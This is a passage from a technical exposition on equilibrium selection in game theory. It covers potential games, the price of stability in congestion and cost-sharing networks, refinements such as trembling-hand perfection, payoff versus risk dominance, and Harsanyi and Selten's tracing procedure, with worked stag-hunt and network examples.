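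Colini-Baldeschi and colleagues prove that the ratio tends to 1 under heavy traffic in any network with polynomial travel times. They also construct an exception with three parallel roads, where travel times oscillate relative to each other as traffic grows and the ratio always stays above 1. They cite empirical work, including a 2008 study of Boston's roads in which the ratio starts at 1 in light traffic, rises unevenly, and returns to 1 as traffic becomes heavy.

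The theorem concerns a continuum of drivers, though, for whom total travel time is the same in every equilibrium. It is good news about the inefficiency that remains after an equilibrium is selected, but it is not evidence about the gap between equilibria. In the two-link game with *k* players and prices of *k* and 1, the worst equilibrium costs *k* times as much as the best, so the gap grows with the number of players.

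## Is the equilibrium with the best potential also the most efficient one?

In the network with links priced at 10 and 1, the equilibrium with the best potential is also the cheapest. In the stag hunt, it is hare-hare, where both hunters are worse off than at stag-stag. Whether this equilibrium is efficient matters because some models of learning with occasional mistakes favour it in the long run, and in some families of games a computer can find it quickly.

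### Where the two agree

If all players always receive the same payoff, that payoff is a potential function, and social welfare is the payoff multiplied by the number of players. The outcome with the highest potential therefore has the highest welfare of any outcome in the game. Players can still get stuck in a worse equilibrium, as in the common-payoff game with equilibria worth 9 and 4.

They can't get stuck if each player may choose any number in an interval and the potential is smooth and concave, or dome-shaped. In an example from Ui (2006), in *Discrete Concavity for Potential Games*, two players choose numbers *x* and *y* between 0 and 1, and both receive

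−*x*² − *y*² + *xy* + *x*/3 + *y*/2.

If neither player can gain from a small change, both slopes must be zero, so −2*x* + *y* + 1/3 = 0 and −2*y* + *x* + 1/2 = 0. The only solution is *x* = 7/18 and *y* = 4/9. Because the function is dome-shaped, it peaks where both slopes are zero, so the only equilibrium is also the best outcome.

Now suppose that each player can choose only 0 or 1. Each gets 0 if both choose 0, −1/6 if both choose 1, and −1/2 or −2/3 if they choose different numbers. Matching on either number is now an equilibrium, and both players are worse off at 1. With the full interval, a player at 1 would gain by lowering the number slightly, but here the player can only switch to 0, which would reduce their payoff.

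Ui gives a condition under which every equilibrium maximises the potential when choices are whole numbers. For any two outcomes that are two single steps apart, at least one outcome a single step from both must have a higher potential than the lower of the two or, if the two have equal potential, one at least as high. The stag hunt fails this condition because stag-stag and hare-hare have potentials of 25 and 40, while both mismatches between them have 0. The prisoner's dilemma meets it because its potential rises from 0 to 1 to 2 as the players defect one after the other.

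The prisoner's dilemma has only one equilibrium, so the potential maximiser is the most efficient equilibrium, but it's also the worst outcome for the pair. A concave potential solves the selection problem without changing the players' incentives. Even a mediator who gives the players private recommendations can't help. Ui cites a 1997 theorem by Abraham Neyman showing that when players choose from intervals and the potential is smooth and concave, every correlated equilibrium is a mixture of potential maximisers. If there is only one maximiser, the mediator has nothing else to recommend.

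### What the potential leaves out

When one player changes strategy, the potential changes by that player's gain, while welfare changes by that gain plus whatever the others gain or lose. In the prisoner's dilemma with payoffs of 5, 1, 6 and 0, a player who defects gains 1 and the partner loses 5. Each defection therefore raises the potential by 1 and lowers welfare by 4.

In the stag hunt, each hunter's payoff is the potential plus a bonus of 65 if the partner plays stag or 20 if the partner plays hare. The potential is 15 higher at hare-hare, but the bonus is 45 higher at stag-stag, so both hunters are better off at stag-stag. If the bonus for a partner who plays stag were 30 instead of 65, each hunter would get 55 at stag-stag, and a lone hare hunter would get 30. A hunter would still lose 25 by switching unilaterally from stag-stag and 40 by switching unilaterally from hare-hare, so the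 equilibria and the potential would be the same as before. But hare-hare would now be the efficient equilibrium, because it gives each hunter 60.

The hunters have identical incentives in these two games, but the efficiency ranking of the equilibria is reversed. Since the potential depends only on incentives, we can't tell from it which equilibrium is efficient unless something else links it to welfare.

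### The minimum-effort game

Goeree and Holt give the potential of the minimum-effort game for *n* players, where *c* is again the cost of a unit of effort. We can compare it with welfare:

potential = min(*e*) − *c* × (sum of all efforts)

welfare = *n* × min(*e*) − *c* × (sum of all efforts).

The potential and welfare both subtract every player's effort costs, but the potential counts the group's output, min(*e*), once, while welfare counts it *n* times because every player receives it. If all players choose the same effort *e*, the potential is *e*(1 − *nc*) and welfare is *ne*(1 − *c*).

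To see where the difference comes from, suppose that all players choose the same effort, then each raise it by one unit, one after another. The first *n* − 1 players each lose *c* because the minimum hasn't changed yet. The last player raises the minimum and gains 1 − *c*. The movers' own gains and losses add up to 1 − *nc*, which is the change in the potential. But the last step also gives each of the other *n* − 1 players an extra 1, which the potential doesn't include.

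Welfare rises with the common effort whenever *c* is below 1, but the potential rises only if *nc* is below 1. If *c* is between 1/*n* and 1, the potential is highest at the lowest effort, which is the worst equilibrium for everyone. If *nc* is exactly 1, every common effort has the same potential. The table shows welfare and potential at the lowest and highest of seven effort levels.

| Players | Cost *c* | *nc* | Potential at effort 1 | Potential at effort 7 | Welfare at effort 1 | Welfare at effort 7 |
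|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 3.5 | 1.5 | 10.5 |
| 2 | 0.50 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 7 |
| 2 | 0.75 | 1.5 | −0.5 | −3.5 | 0.5 | 3.5 |
| 10 | 0.05 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 3.5 | 9.5 | 66.5 |
| 10 | 0.25 | 2.5 | −1.5 | −10.5 | 7.5 | 52.5 |
| 10 | 0.75 | 7.5 | −6.5 | −45.5 | 2.5 | 17.5 |

With two players, the equilibrium with the highest potential differs from the most efficient one when the cost of effort is above 0.5. With ten players, this happens at costs above 0.1. At a cost of 0.25, potential is greatest at the highest effort in a group of three and at the lowest effort in a group of five, although a player's payoff at any common effort doesn't depend on group size. Goeree and Holt varied the cost in the laboratory to test whether people respond to it as potential maximization predicts.

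The efficiency lost by playing the equilibrium that maximises the potential has no general limit. If players could choose zero effort, the lowest-effort equilibrium would be worth nothing.

### The potential method

For some games, it's possible to show that potential and social cost can't drift too far apart. Let *C* be the total cost and Φ the potential in a game stated in costs, and suppose that every outcome *s* satisfies

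*C*(*s*)/*A* ≤ Φ(*s*) ≤ *B* · *C*(*s*)

for two known positive numbers *A* and *B*. If *s* now stands for the outcome with the lowest potential and *o* for the one with the lowest cost, then

*C*(*s*) ≤ *A* · Φ(*s*) ≤ *A* · Φ(*o*) ≤ *A* · *B* · *C*(*o*).

The middle step holds because no outcome has a lower potential than *s*, and the other two follow directly from the assumption. Since the potential minimiser is an equilibrium, the price of stability is at most *A* · *B*. An analyst can prove this bound without working out what the best equilibrium looks like.

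Anshelevich and colleagues used this method for networks whose users split the price of each link equally. A link with price *p* and *x* users adds *p* to the total cost and *p*(1 + 1/2 + … + 1/*x*) to the potential. With *n* players, the sum in brackets is at least 1 and at most

H*ₙ* = 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/*n*,

known as the *n*th harmonic number. The potential is therefore at least the total cost and at most H*ₙ* times the total cost. This makes *A* = 1 and *B* = H*ₙ*, so the potential minimiser costs at most H*ₙ* times the optimum. The bound grows slowly, from 2.93 for ten players to about 7.5 for a thousand and 14.4 for a million.

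The proof only requires an equilibrium whose potential is no higher than the optimum's. If the players start at the optimum and take turns lowering their own costs, the potential falls with every move, so the equilibrium they reach also costs at most Hₙ times as much as the optimum.

The bound can't be lower for networks with one-way links. To see this, suppose *n* players can either share a path that costs 1 + ε, where ε is small and positive, or take private paths that cost 1, 1/2, 1/3 and so on down to 1/*n*. Sharing is optimal and has a potential of (1 + ε)H*ₙ*. In the only equilibrium, everyone takes a private path, and the potential and total cost are both H*ₙ*. Moving from the optimum to the equilibrium therefore lowers the potential only slightly but multiplies the total cost by nearly H*ₙ*.

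This example depends on the links being one-way. All players start from the same point, and the shared path leads to a junction with a free link to each player's destination. If the links worked both ways, everyone could take the private path priced at 1/*n* to its owner's destination, follow the free link back to the junction, and continue to their own destinations. The total cost would be only 1/*n*, and no player would want to switch to another path.

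A similar comparison between potential and welfare limits the loss when groups of players can change strategies together. In *Strong Price of Anarchy and Coalitional Dynamics*, Bachrach, Syrgkanis and colleagues (2018) consider games with non-negative payoffs in which the potential is always between λ and μ times welfare. The potential maximiser then has at least λ/μ of the highest possible welfare. They prove that every strong equilibrium, in which no group can deviate and make all its members better off, has at least λ/(1 + μ) of the highest possible welfare.

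For the second result, let *s* be a strong equilibrium and *o* the optimum. If all players switched from *s* to *o* together, at least one would not gain. We set this player aside, still playing as in *s*, and repeat the argument with the remaining players until nobody is left. Each player's payoff in *s* is at least what he or she would get in the group switch after which we set that player aside. The outcomes of consecutive switches differ in only one player's strategy, so they form a chain of single moves from *s* to *o*, and the movers' gains along it add up to Φ(*o*) − Φ(*s*). Welfare in *s* is therefore at least this difference, which gives the bound. However, strong equilibria are rarer than ordinary ones, and some small cost-sharing games have none.

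### Roads with affine costs

The method also works for congestion games in which a resource with *x* users has a cost per user of *ax* + *b*. Such a resource adds *ax*² + *bx* to the total cost and *ax*(*x* + 1)/2 + *bx* to the potential. The potential is therefore between half the total cost and the total cost, so the potential minimiser has a total cost at most twice the optimum.

Christodoulou and Koutsoupias (2005), in *On the price of anarchy and stability of correlated equilibria*, got a better bound by also using the fact that the potential minimiser is an equilibrium. Let *x* be the number of users of a resource at the potential minimiser *s* and *y* the number at the optimum *o*. Doubling both sides of Φ(*s*) ≤ Φ(*o*) gives

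*C*(*s*) + Σ (*a* + *b*)*x* ≤ *C*(*o*) + Σ (*a* + *b*)*y*,

where the sums run over all resources. The proof of the 5/2 bound on the price of anarchy showed that every equilibrium also satisfies

*C*(*s*) ≤ Σ [*a*(*x* + 1) + *b*] · *y*.

Adding the two and collecting terms, we get

2*C*(*s*) ≤ Σ *a*(*xy* + *y*² + 2*y* − *x*) + Σ *b*(3*y* − *x*).

For non-negative integers *x* and *y*, *xy* + 2*y* − *x* is at most *x*²/8 + 2*y*², because the right side minus the left, multiplied by 8, equals (*x* − 4(*y* − 1))² + 16(*y* − 1). This is non-negative when *y* is at least 1, and when *y* is 0 it equals *x*² + 8*x*, which is also non-negative. The right-hand side of the sum is therefore at most *C*(*s*)/8 + 3*C*(*o*), and rearranging gives *C*(*s*) ≤ 1.6 · *C*(*o*).

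Christodoulou and Koutsoupias also constructed games with affine costs whose price of stability approaches 1 + 1/√3, or about 1.577, as the number of players grows. In these games, every player has a strategy that is best whatever the others do, so there is no better equilibrium to select. In *Tight Bounds for Selfish and Greedy Load Balancing* (2011), Flammini and colleagues proved a matching upper bound.

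The worst equilibrium in this family can have 2.5 times the optimal cost, so the potential minimiser has a much better guarantee. In the triangle network that attains 2.5, the potential is 4 when everyone travels directly and 8 when everyone takes a detour. The potential minimiser there is direct travel, which is efficient.

### When the potential minimiser is not good enough

The potential method bounds the price of stability by bounding the inefficiency of the equilibrium with the best potential. If that equilibrium is bad and another is good, the bound is too pessimistic. This happens in undirected broadcast games. In these games, every link works both ways, the players who use a link split its price equally, and every point of the network has a player who wants to connect to a common source. The most efficient solution is the cheapest tree that connects all the points.

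Kawase and Makino (2012), in *Nash Equilibria with Minimum Potential in Undirected Broadcast Games*, showed that the potential minimiser can cost on the order of √(log log *n*) times the optimum, a ratio that grows extremely slowly but without limit. Bilò, Flammini and Moscardelli (2013), in *The Price of Stability for Undirected Broadcast Network Design*, then proved that the best equilibrium always costs at most a constant times the optimum. So in some large networks the potential minimiser is not the most efficient equilibrium, and the ratio between their costs can be arbitrarily large.

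The proof by Bilò and colleagues builds a low-cost equilibrium by starting from the optimal tree and letting players lower their own costs step by step. The danger is that players will add many expensive links outside the tree. But a player who adds such a link also gives everyone nearby a new route. If players who are close together in the tree have similar costs, either the player soon drops the new link or so many neighbours join it that a large part of the tree is again in use.

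As the players move, however, the costs of neighbours can drift apart. Bilò and colleagues then reroute some players along the tree to bring these costs closer together, a step they call homogenization. The rerouted players might not choose this themselves, but it lowers the potential, as does every other step of the construction. The construction must therefore eventually stop, and it stops at an equilibrium, though not necessarily at the potential minimiser. The constant can't be below 20/11, or about 1.82, because earlier work had found broadcast games with a price of stability that high.

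Kawase's master's thesis, *Potential Minimisation in Network Design Games* (in Japanese), also shows that the cost of the potential minimiser in broadcast games is at most on the order of √(log *n*) times the optimum. This is better than the general H*ₙ* bound, which grows like log *n*, but still far above the known lower bound of √(log log *n*).

### Judging only the potential minimisers

If players can be expected to end up at a potential minimiser, the relevant loss is the loss there, rather than at the best or worst equilibrium. One can measure it by dividing the cost of the worst potential minimiser by the lowest possible cost. Kawase credits this ratio to Arash Asadpour and Amin Saberi, who called it the inefficiency ratio of stable equilibria in 2009. The thesis calls it the potential-optimal price of anarchy and adds a potential-optimal price of stability, which uses the best potential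 minimiser instead.

The two versions differ only if several outcomes tie for the lowest potential. This happens in Pigou's example with ten drivers, where one road takes 10 minutes and the other takes as many minutes as it has drivers. If all ten use the second road, the potential is 1 + 2 + … + 10 = 55. If one of them moves to the first road, the potential is still 45 + 10 = 55. Both outcomes minimise the potential, so the two ratios equal the game's price of anarchy (4/3) and price of stability (about 1.21).

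In some congestion games, the potential minimiser has the same worst-case guarantee as the best equilibrium. Kleer and Schäfer (2017), in *Potential Function Minimizers of Combinatorial Congestion Games*, studied a class that includes networks where all players start from the same place. They proved that the potential minimiser costs at most 4/3 of the optimum with affine costs and about 1.63 times the optimum with quadratic costs. The same limits hold for every equilibrium when there is a continuum of drivers. No better limit is possible for the price of stability in this class, so selecting the best equilibrium would not improve the worst case.

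In load balancing, each player puts a job on one of *m* identical machines and wants a machine with a low load, while the social cost is the load on the busiest machine. *The price of anarchy and stability in general noisy best-response dynamics* (Penna, 2015) compares several ratios of social cost to the optimum for this game. The best equilibrium always attains the optimum, while the worst pure equilibrium can have a social cost 2 − 2/(*m* + 1) times the optimum, which is close to 2 when there are many machines. Asadpour and Saberi proved that the ratio for a potential minimiser is at most 1.5, and later work showed that its worst case is between 7/6 and 4/3. A potential minimiser therefore has a much better worst-case guarantee than an arbitrary equilibrium, but it is not always efficient.

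Penna also shows that this advantage depends on players changing strategies one at a time. If several can move at once, everyone on a crowded machine may switch to the same emptier one. In Penna's example, all jobs are equal and there is one fewer than would fill the machines evenly. Any group of players can revise together, with rare mistakes. Long-run play then includes outcomes with every job on a single machine, which are not equilibria and cost almost *m* times the optimum. In cost sharing over parallel links, by contrast, if one link is cheapest, the players end up on it in the long run even when they can move together.

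### Games without an exact potential

Some games have only an ordinal potential, which still guarantees a pure equilibrium but doesn't single one out. The stag hunt has an exact potential, which is highest at hare-hare. But we could also assign 50 to stag-stag, 40 to hare-hare and 0 to both mismatches. This function rises with every improving move, so it is an ordinal potential, and it is highest at stag-stag.

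Other games have no potential of either kind. In *The Price of Stability of Weighted Congestion Games*, Christodoulou, Gairing and colleagues (2018) study congestion games in which some players send more traffic than others. With affine costs, these games still have a potential, which gives a price of stability of at most 2. With polynomial costs of higher degree, the games may not even have a pure equilibrium.

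The best equilibrium can also be far less efficient when players send different amounts of traffic than when they all send the same amount. If the cost of each resource is a polynomial of degree at most *d*, the price of stability is at most *d* + 1 when the amounts are equal, but Christodoulou and colleagues show that it can grow exponentially with *d* when they differ. Their examples have a single equilibrium, so the loss comes from incentives rather than from the choice of equilibrium. In cost-sharing networks where users pay for links in proportion to their traffic, Anshelevich and colleagues found that the price of stability can grow in proportion to the number of players, instead of with its logarithm.

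Christodoulou and colleagues get better guarantees by relaxing the definition of equilibrium. In an α-approximate equilibrium, no player can cut their cost by more than a factor of α by switching strategy alone. To find one, they construct an approximate potential, a function that falls whenever a player makes such a switch. No such switch is left at the function's minimum, so that outcome is an α-approximate equilibrium. If the function also stays close enough to the social cost, the potential method again limits the efficiency loss.

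In this way, they prove that some approximate equilibrium has a cost of at most (*d* + 3)/2 times the optimum, which is 2.5 times for quadratic costs. The factor α can be a fairly small constant if all players send similar amounts of traffic, and it rises toward *d* + 1 as the differences grow. At α = *d* + 1 the optimum itself is an approximate equilibrium, but with quadratic costs some players' costs might then be three times what they would be after switching.

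## Can reasoning alone pick out one equilibrium?

Two hunters who have never met and can't talk may hope to work out which animal to hunt if each knows the payoffs and knows that the other is rational. Game theorists first tried to solve this problem by adding conditions to the definition of equilibrium, hoping that only one equilibrium would meet them all. Later they compared equilibria directly, by payoff or by risk.

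### Equilibria that survive mistakes

A refinement is an extra condition on Nash equilibrium. In 1975 Reinhard Selten proposed the best-known one, trembling-hand perfection. He supposed that players sometimes make mistakes, so that each of them picks every available strategy with at least a small probability. An equilibrium is trembling-hand perfect if, for some pattern of mistakes, equilibria of the game with mistakes approach it as the probability of mistakes goes to zero. Roger Myerson's proper equilibrium adds the assumption that if one mistake would lower a player's payoff more than another, the player makes it far less often.

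Such a condition removes the bad equilibrium in the example of ten players who split the price of a link. When all ten use the link priced at 10, each pays 1 and would also pay 1 after switching alone to the link priced at 1. But if one other player chooses the cheap link by mistake, staying costs 1.11 and switching costs only 0.50. Any chance of mistakes therefore makes the cheap link better, so the bad equilibrium is not trembling-hand perfect.

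If the cheap link costs 1.05 instead, the bad equilibrium is strict, because a player who switches alone loses 0.05. Switching still raises the player's expected cost as long as each of the others deviates with a probability below about 0.9%. Trembling-hand perfection concerns mistakes whose probability approaches zero, so the bad equilibrium now survives.

Every strict equilibrium survives for the same reason, and van Damme (2002) points out in *Strategic Equilibrium* that strict equilibria pass every test of this kind that theorists had proposed. A stag hunter sticks to stag as long as his partner's chance of choosing hare is below 5/13, and a hare hunter sticks to hare as long as his partner's chance of choosing stag is below 8/13. Even the mixed equilibrium is trembling-hand perfect, because each hunter already chooses each animal with positive probability. Ehud Kalai and Dov Samet's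 persistence, a different condition, removes the mixed equilibrium but keeps both pure ones.

A refinement can remove the better equilibrium. Pigou's example with ten drivers has one equilibrium in which all of them use the congestible road, and a faster one in which a single driver uses the road that always takes 10 minutes. The congestible road takes at most 10 minutes, and less whenever another driver leaves it, so that single driver would switch to it if mistakes were possible, and only the slower equilibrium is trembling-hand perfect.

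The potential can't separate these two equilibria, since it is 55 in both. Van Megen, Facchini and colleagues (1996), in *Strong Nash Equilibria and the Potential Maximizer*, prove that all Nash equilibria tie in this way in a class of congestion games. In these games, each player chooses one resource from the same list, all users of a resource get the same payoff, and that payoff never rises as others join. Every Nash equilibrium then maximizes the potential, and no group of players can all gain by switching away from it together.

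Carbonell-Nicolau and McLean (2014), in *Refinements of Nash equilibrium in potential games*, show that at least one potential maximiser is always a pure trembling-hand perfect equilibrium. They start from the fact that a potential game with mistakes is still a potential game, whose potential is the expected value of the original potential given the mistakes. An outcome that maximises this new potential is an equilibrium of the game with mistakes. As the mistakes vanish, such outcomes get arbitrarily close to some maximiser of the original potential, which is therefore trembling-hand perfect.

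In most finite potential games, only one outcome has the highest potential. Carbonell-Nicolau and McLean prove that this outcome is then strictly perfect, meaning that it survives every pattern of small mistakes. Selecting the potential maximiser therefore usually satisfies these refinements too. But stag-stag is also strictly perfect, despite its lower potential, so the theorem gives no reason to prefer hare-hare.

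### Focal points and payoff dominance

Thomas Schelling argued in *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960) that people often coordinate on an outcome because it stands out. Such an outcome is called a focal point, and it may stand out for reasons that the payoffs don't reflect. In an experiment that Judith Mehta, Chris Starmer and Robert Sugden published in 1994, people had to name an English city and earned money if an unseen partner named the same one. Any city would have been an equilibrium if both partners named it, but most people chose London.

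Payoffs can also make an equilibrium stand out. One equilibrium payoff-dominates another if every player is better off in it, as both hunters are at stag-stag. Van Damme and Carlsson (1993), in *Equilibrium selection in stag hunt games*, describe how a follower of Schelling might defend choosing stag. The argument would be that both hunters know they would persuade each other to hunt stag if they could communicate, so they can act on that agreement without speaking.

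Each hunter chooses an animal, but neither can choose between 90 and 60 alone. Stag is the better choice only if the other hunter's chance of playing stag is above 8/13. His reason to expect this would have to be that she expects it of him, and her reason would have to be the same. Their shared preference for stag-stag doesn't give either of them an initial reason to expect stag. If each instead expects the other to hunt hare, those expectations justify each other just as well. Van Damme and Carlsson remark that arguments for payoff dominance "almost amount to simply postulating collective rationality".

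They test the reader's intuition with a bet. You win $10,000 if a stranger accepts a similar bet, and lose $90,000 if the stranger declines. Both of you are better off if both accept than if both decline, but accepting has a positive expected value only if you are more than 90% sure the stranger will accept. They suspect that many people would hesitate even after talking it over.

Robert Aumann argued in 1990 that talking may be useless in a game like this. A hunter who plans to hunt hare gets 65 if his partner hunts stag and 60 if she doesn't. So he wants her to hunt stag whatever he plans to do, and she learns nothing about his plans from his promise to hunt stag.

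Reasoning as a group can also undermine the equilibrium it is meant to support. In an example from van Damme, a third player can stay out, which gives all three players 1, or let the other two play. If those two both choose action *a*, all three get 2. If both choose *b*, they get 3 each and the third player gets nothing. If they choose differently, everyone gets nothing. The equilibrium in which all three get 2 payoff-dominates the one in which the third player stays out. But the other two would gain by switching to *b* together, so the third player has good reason to stay out. Anyone who assumes that all three can reason as a team must therefore explain what prevents those two from doing so on their own.

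### Risk dominance

In *A General Theory of Equilibrium Selection in Games*, Harsanyi and Selten (1988) developed a second criterion that relies only on individual reasoning. One equilibrium risk-dominates another if it is less risky when players don't know which of the two to expect. In a game with two players, two actions each and two strict equilibria, the risk-dominant equilibrium is the one with the larger product of the players' deviation losses. A player's deviation loss is the amount that player would lose if only that player left the equilibrium.

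In the running stag hunt, the product of the two players' losses from deviating is 25 × 25 = 625 at stag-stag and 40 × 40 = 1,600 at hare-hare, so hare-hare is risk-dominant. Because the game is symmetric, it is enough to compare 25 with 40, or to compare the two actions' expected payoffs against an opponent who is equally likely to play either. Stag yields (90 + 20)/2 = 55 and hare yields (65 + 60)/2 = 62.5.

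The basin of attraction of stag is the highest probability of the other player choosing hare at which stag is still a best reply. Here it is 25/65, or about 38%. Stag is risk-dominant when its basin is larger than one half, so the size of the basin shows how far the game is from that threshold. With the other payoffs unchanged, the reward for hunting stag together would have to rise from 90 to more than 105 for stag to become risk-dominant.

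The shortcut with the 50-50 opponent can go wrong when the players' payoffs differ. Guisasola and Saari (2020), in *With Potential Games, Which Outcome Is Better?*, give this example:

| | Left | Right |
|---|---|---|
| Top | 10, 11 | 2, 7 |
| Bottom | 8, 4 | 8, 6 |

The pure equilibria are top-left and bottom-right. Top-left is better for both players, but bottom-right is risk-dominant because its product of losses is 6 × 2 = 12, compared with 2 × 4 = 8 for top-left. If each player expects the other to choose either action with equal probability, the row player does best with bottom and the column player with left. This leads to bottom-left, with payoffs of 8 and 4, which isn't an equilibrium.

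Harsanyi and Selten derived the product rule from four axioms. First, for any two strict equilibria, either one dominates the other or they tie. Second, they tie in a symmetric game where the players prefer different equilibria, such as the battle of the sexes. Third, making an equilibrium more attractive to a player never counts against it. Fourth, if two games have the same best replies to every belief, the comparison must have the same result in both.

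The last axiom rules out payoff dominance as a criterion. If the bonus a hunter gets when his partner plays stag falls from 65 to 30, hare-hare becomes the payoff-dominant equilibrium, but every best reply stays the same. Someone who thinks only best replies should matter must ignore this change. A defender of payoff dominance has to hold that the bonus gives the hunters a reason to expect each other to play stag, even though no hunter can affect his own bonus.

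### The link to the potential

The potential also leaves out the bonus, and in two-player, two-action games it leads to the same choice as risk dominance. In a symmetric game, we can set the potential of a mismatch to 0, so the potential of each equilibrium equals its deviation loss, which is 25 at stag-stag and 40 at hare-hare. The equilibrium with the higher potential is therefore the risk-dominant one.

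Guisasola and Saari prove this for every two-player, two-action potential game with two strict equilibria, symmetric or not. Suppose one equilibrium's potential is *D* higher than the other's. From any mismatch, one player can switch to reach the high-potential equilibrium, and the other can switch to reach the low-potential one. Both switches start from the same potential, so the first player gains *D* more than the second. Each player would lose the same amount by switching back. Each player's loss from leaving the high-potential equilibrium is therefore *D* more than the other player's loss from leaving the low-potential one, so the product of the two players' losses is larger at the high-potential equilibrium.

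### The tracing procedure

For larger games, Harsanyi and Selten define risk dominance through the tracing procedure, a model of how uncertain players could reach an equilibrium. The procedure starts with the players' expectations of each other. In the stag hunt, each hunter supposes that his partner already knows the solution, and he assigns probability *z* to that solution being stag-stag. He will hunt stag if *z* is above 8/13. His partner doesn't know his *z* and treats every value between 0 and 1 as equally likely, so she expects him to hunt stag with probability 5/13, and he expects the same of her.

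Against these expectations, stag yields about 47 and hare about 62, so both hunters plan to hunt hare. But these plans don't match the expectations, which gave each hunter only an 8/13 chance of choosing hare. The procedure closes this gap gradually. It gives weight 1 − *t* to a hunter's payoff against the initial expectations and weight *t* to his payoff against his partner's current plan, then raises *t* from 0 to 1, following the equilibrium along the way. When *t* reaches 1, the initial expectations no longer count and the hunters are playing the real game. In the stag hunt, neither hunter ever wants to abandon hare, so the path ends at hare-hare.

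If the hunters' initial plans differ, the outcome depends on who switches first. Suppose both hunters instead start by expecting the row player to hunt stag with probability 0.5 and the column player with probability 0.9. The row player then plans to hunt stag, and the column player plans to hunt hare. As *t* rises, the column player would switch at about *t* = 0.23 and the row player at about *t* = 0.32. The column player switches first, which removes the row player's reason to change, and both hunt stag. If the row player's initial probability is 0.3 instead, the column player would not switch until *t* = 0.45, so the row player switches first and both hunt hare.

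When both players would switch at the same moment, the path branches and the procedure has no unique result. A logarithmic version avoids this by adding to the payoffs a penalty that keeps players from giving any strategy zero probability. The penalty disappears at the end of the procedure.

In *Logarithmic Tracing and Equilibrium Selection in Asymmetric Coordination Games*, Dong and Zhang (2026) analyzed a related procedure for pure coordination games, in which players get something only if they all choose the same action. The players start by choosing every action with equal probability, and payoffs then gain weight relative to a logarithmic term. With two players and any number of actions, the procedure leads to the outcome with the largest √*a* + √*b*, where *a* and *b* are the two players' payoffs. Earlier work had shown this for two actions.

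The square of this sum is *a* + *b* + 2√(*ab*), so the rule combines total payoff with the product that determines risk dominance in these games. Suppose one outcome pays 16 and 1. If the alternative pays 5 each, 4 + 1 is more than 2√5, or about 4.47, so the rule selects the unequal outcome even though the equal one is risk-dominant. If the alternative pays 7 each, the rule selects the equal outcome even though its total payoff is lower.

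The rule fails with three players. Dong and Zhang compare an outcome that pays 16, 1 and 1 with one that pays 4.41 each. The square roots of the payoffs add up to 6 in the first outcome and 6.3 in the second, so under the rule the path should lead to the second, but it leads to the first. Their result also doesn't cover the stag hunt, because a player who hunts hare still gets something when the other hunts stag.

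### More hunters and more actions

With more than two players, theorists who agree on comparing risks can still disagree about which equilibrium to select. Van Damme and Carlsson examine stag hunts in which hare yields a guaranteed payoff *x* between 0 and 1. In the simplest case, stag yields 1 if all *n* hunters choose it and nothing otherwise. A hunter should then choose stag if the probability that all the others will choose it is above *x*. Methods of comparing risks derive this probability differently, so they differ in the highest value of *x* at which they select stag.

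| Method | Assumption about the other hunters | 2 hunters | 3 hunters | 5 hunters | 10 hunters |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unilateral deviation stability (Werner Güth) | All act as one, with a 50% chance of stag | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Risk dominance by tracing (Harsanyi and Selten) | Each independently plays stag with probability 1 − *x* | 0.50 | 0.38 | 0.28 | 0.18 |
| Highest potential | Every possible number of stag hunters is equally likely | 0.50 | 0.33 | 0.20 | 0.10 |
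| Resistance dominance (Güth and Bernd Kalkofen) | Each independently tosses a coin | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.06 | 0.002 |

With ten hunters and a hare worth 0.15, tracing selects stag and the potential selects hare. In every cell of the table, the hunters are better off if they all hunt stag than if they all hunt hare, since *x* is below 1. The game is a minimum-effort game with two effort levels and an effort cost *c* equal to *x*, so the potential's threshold of 1/*n* is the familiar condition *nc* < 1. Van Damme and Carlsson find that slight uncertainty about payoffs leads to this threshold too.

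Risk dominance compares equilibria in pairs, and in games with more actions the comparisons can form a cycle, with *A* dominating *B*, *B* dominating *C* and *C* dominating *A*. *p-Dominance and Belief Potential* (Shin, Rob and Morris, 1995) introduced a criterion for games with many actions, *p*-dominance, that avoids pairwise comparisons. An equilibrium is *p*-dominant if each player should keep to it whenever he believes that the others will do so with probability at least *p*, whatever they might do otherwise. Hare-hare is *p*-dominant when *p* is at least 5/13, and stag-stag when *p* is at least 8/13. In a game with two players and two actions, an equilibrium that is *p*-dominant for some *p* below one half is also risk dominant, but a larger game may have no such equilibrium.

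### A theory for every game

Harsanyi and Selten wanted a theory that would select exactly one equilibrium in every game, using only the game's mathematical structure. This excludes focal points that depend on names or customs. It also means that a symmetric game must have a symmetric solution. In the battle of the sexes, where the pure equilibria give the players payoffs of 2 and 1 or 1 and 2, the only symmetric equilibrium is mixed. Each player chooses their preferred option with probability 2/3 and has an expected payoff of only 2/3. Both would do better in either pure equilibrium, but the structure of the game gives no reason to favour one player over the other.

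When payoff dominance and risk dominance conflict, Harsanyi and Selten gave priority to payoff dominance, so their theory selects stag-stag in the running stag hunt example. In many games, however, payoff dominance can't select an equilibrium because none is best for everyone. *General Social Agents* (2025) applies a slightly modified version of their procedure to a large collection of games. Among the games with several symmetric equilibria, the procedure selected a payoff-dominant equilibrium in 328 and a risk-dominant one in 1,026.

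Harsanyi and Selten knew their case for this priority was weak. They discussed Aumann's argument in a postscript and, as van Damme reports, conceded that players can't generally be expected to reach the payoff-dominant equilibrium unless "payoff dominance is part of the rationality concept they are using". Payoff dominance is then an assumption about rational players that doesn't follow from the pursuit of their individual interests.

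Harsanyi later dropped the assumption. *A new theory of equilibrium selection for games with complete information* (Harsanyi, 1995) measures how strong an incentive each player has to use each strategy, estimates a theoretical probability for every equilibrium from these measures, and selects the most probable one as the solution. The theory compares the risks of all equilibria at once, which avoids the cycles that pairwise comparisons can produce, and it does not use payoff dominance.

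A 1996 theorem by Henk Norde and colleagues limits what any such theory can achieve. Suppose some players commit to the strategies that a theory recommends. The others now face a smaller game, and it seems natural to require that the theory recommend the same strategies to them in that game. But any equilibrium of any game can be part of the only equilibrium of some larger game. In the stag hunt, there is a larger game whose only equilibrium has the two hunters playing stag, and another whose only equilibrium has them playing hare. A theory must therefore allow both equilibria of the stag hunt if it meets the requirement, recommends something in every game and recommends that a lone player maximise his payoff. Norde and colleagues proved that the only theory satisfying these three conditions is Nash equilibrium itself, which does not select among equilibria.

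## What does slight uncertainty about payoffs select?

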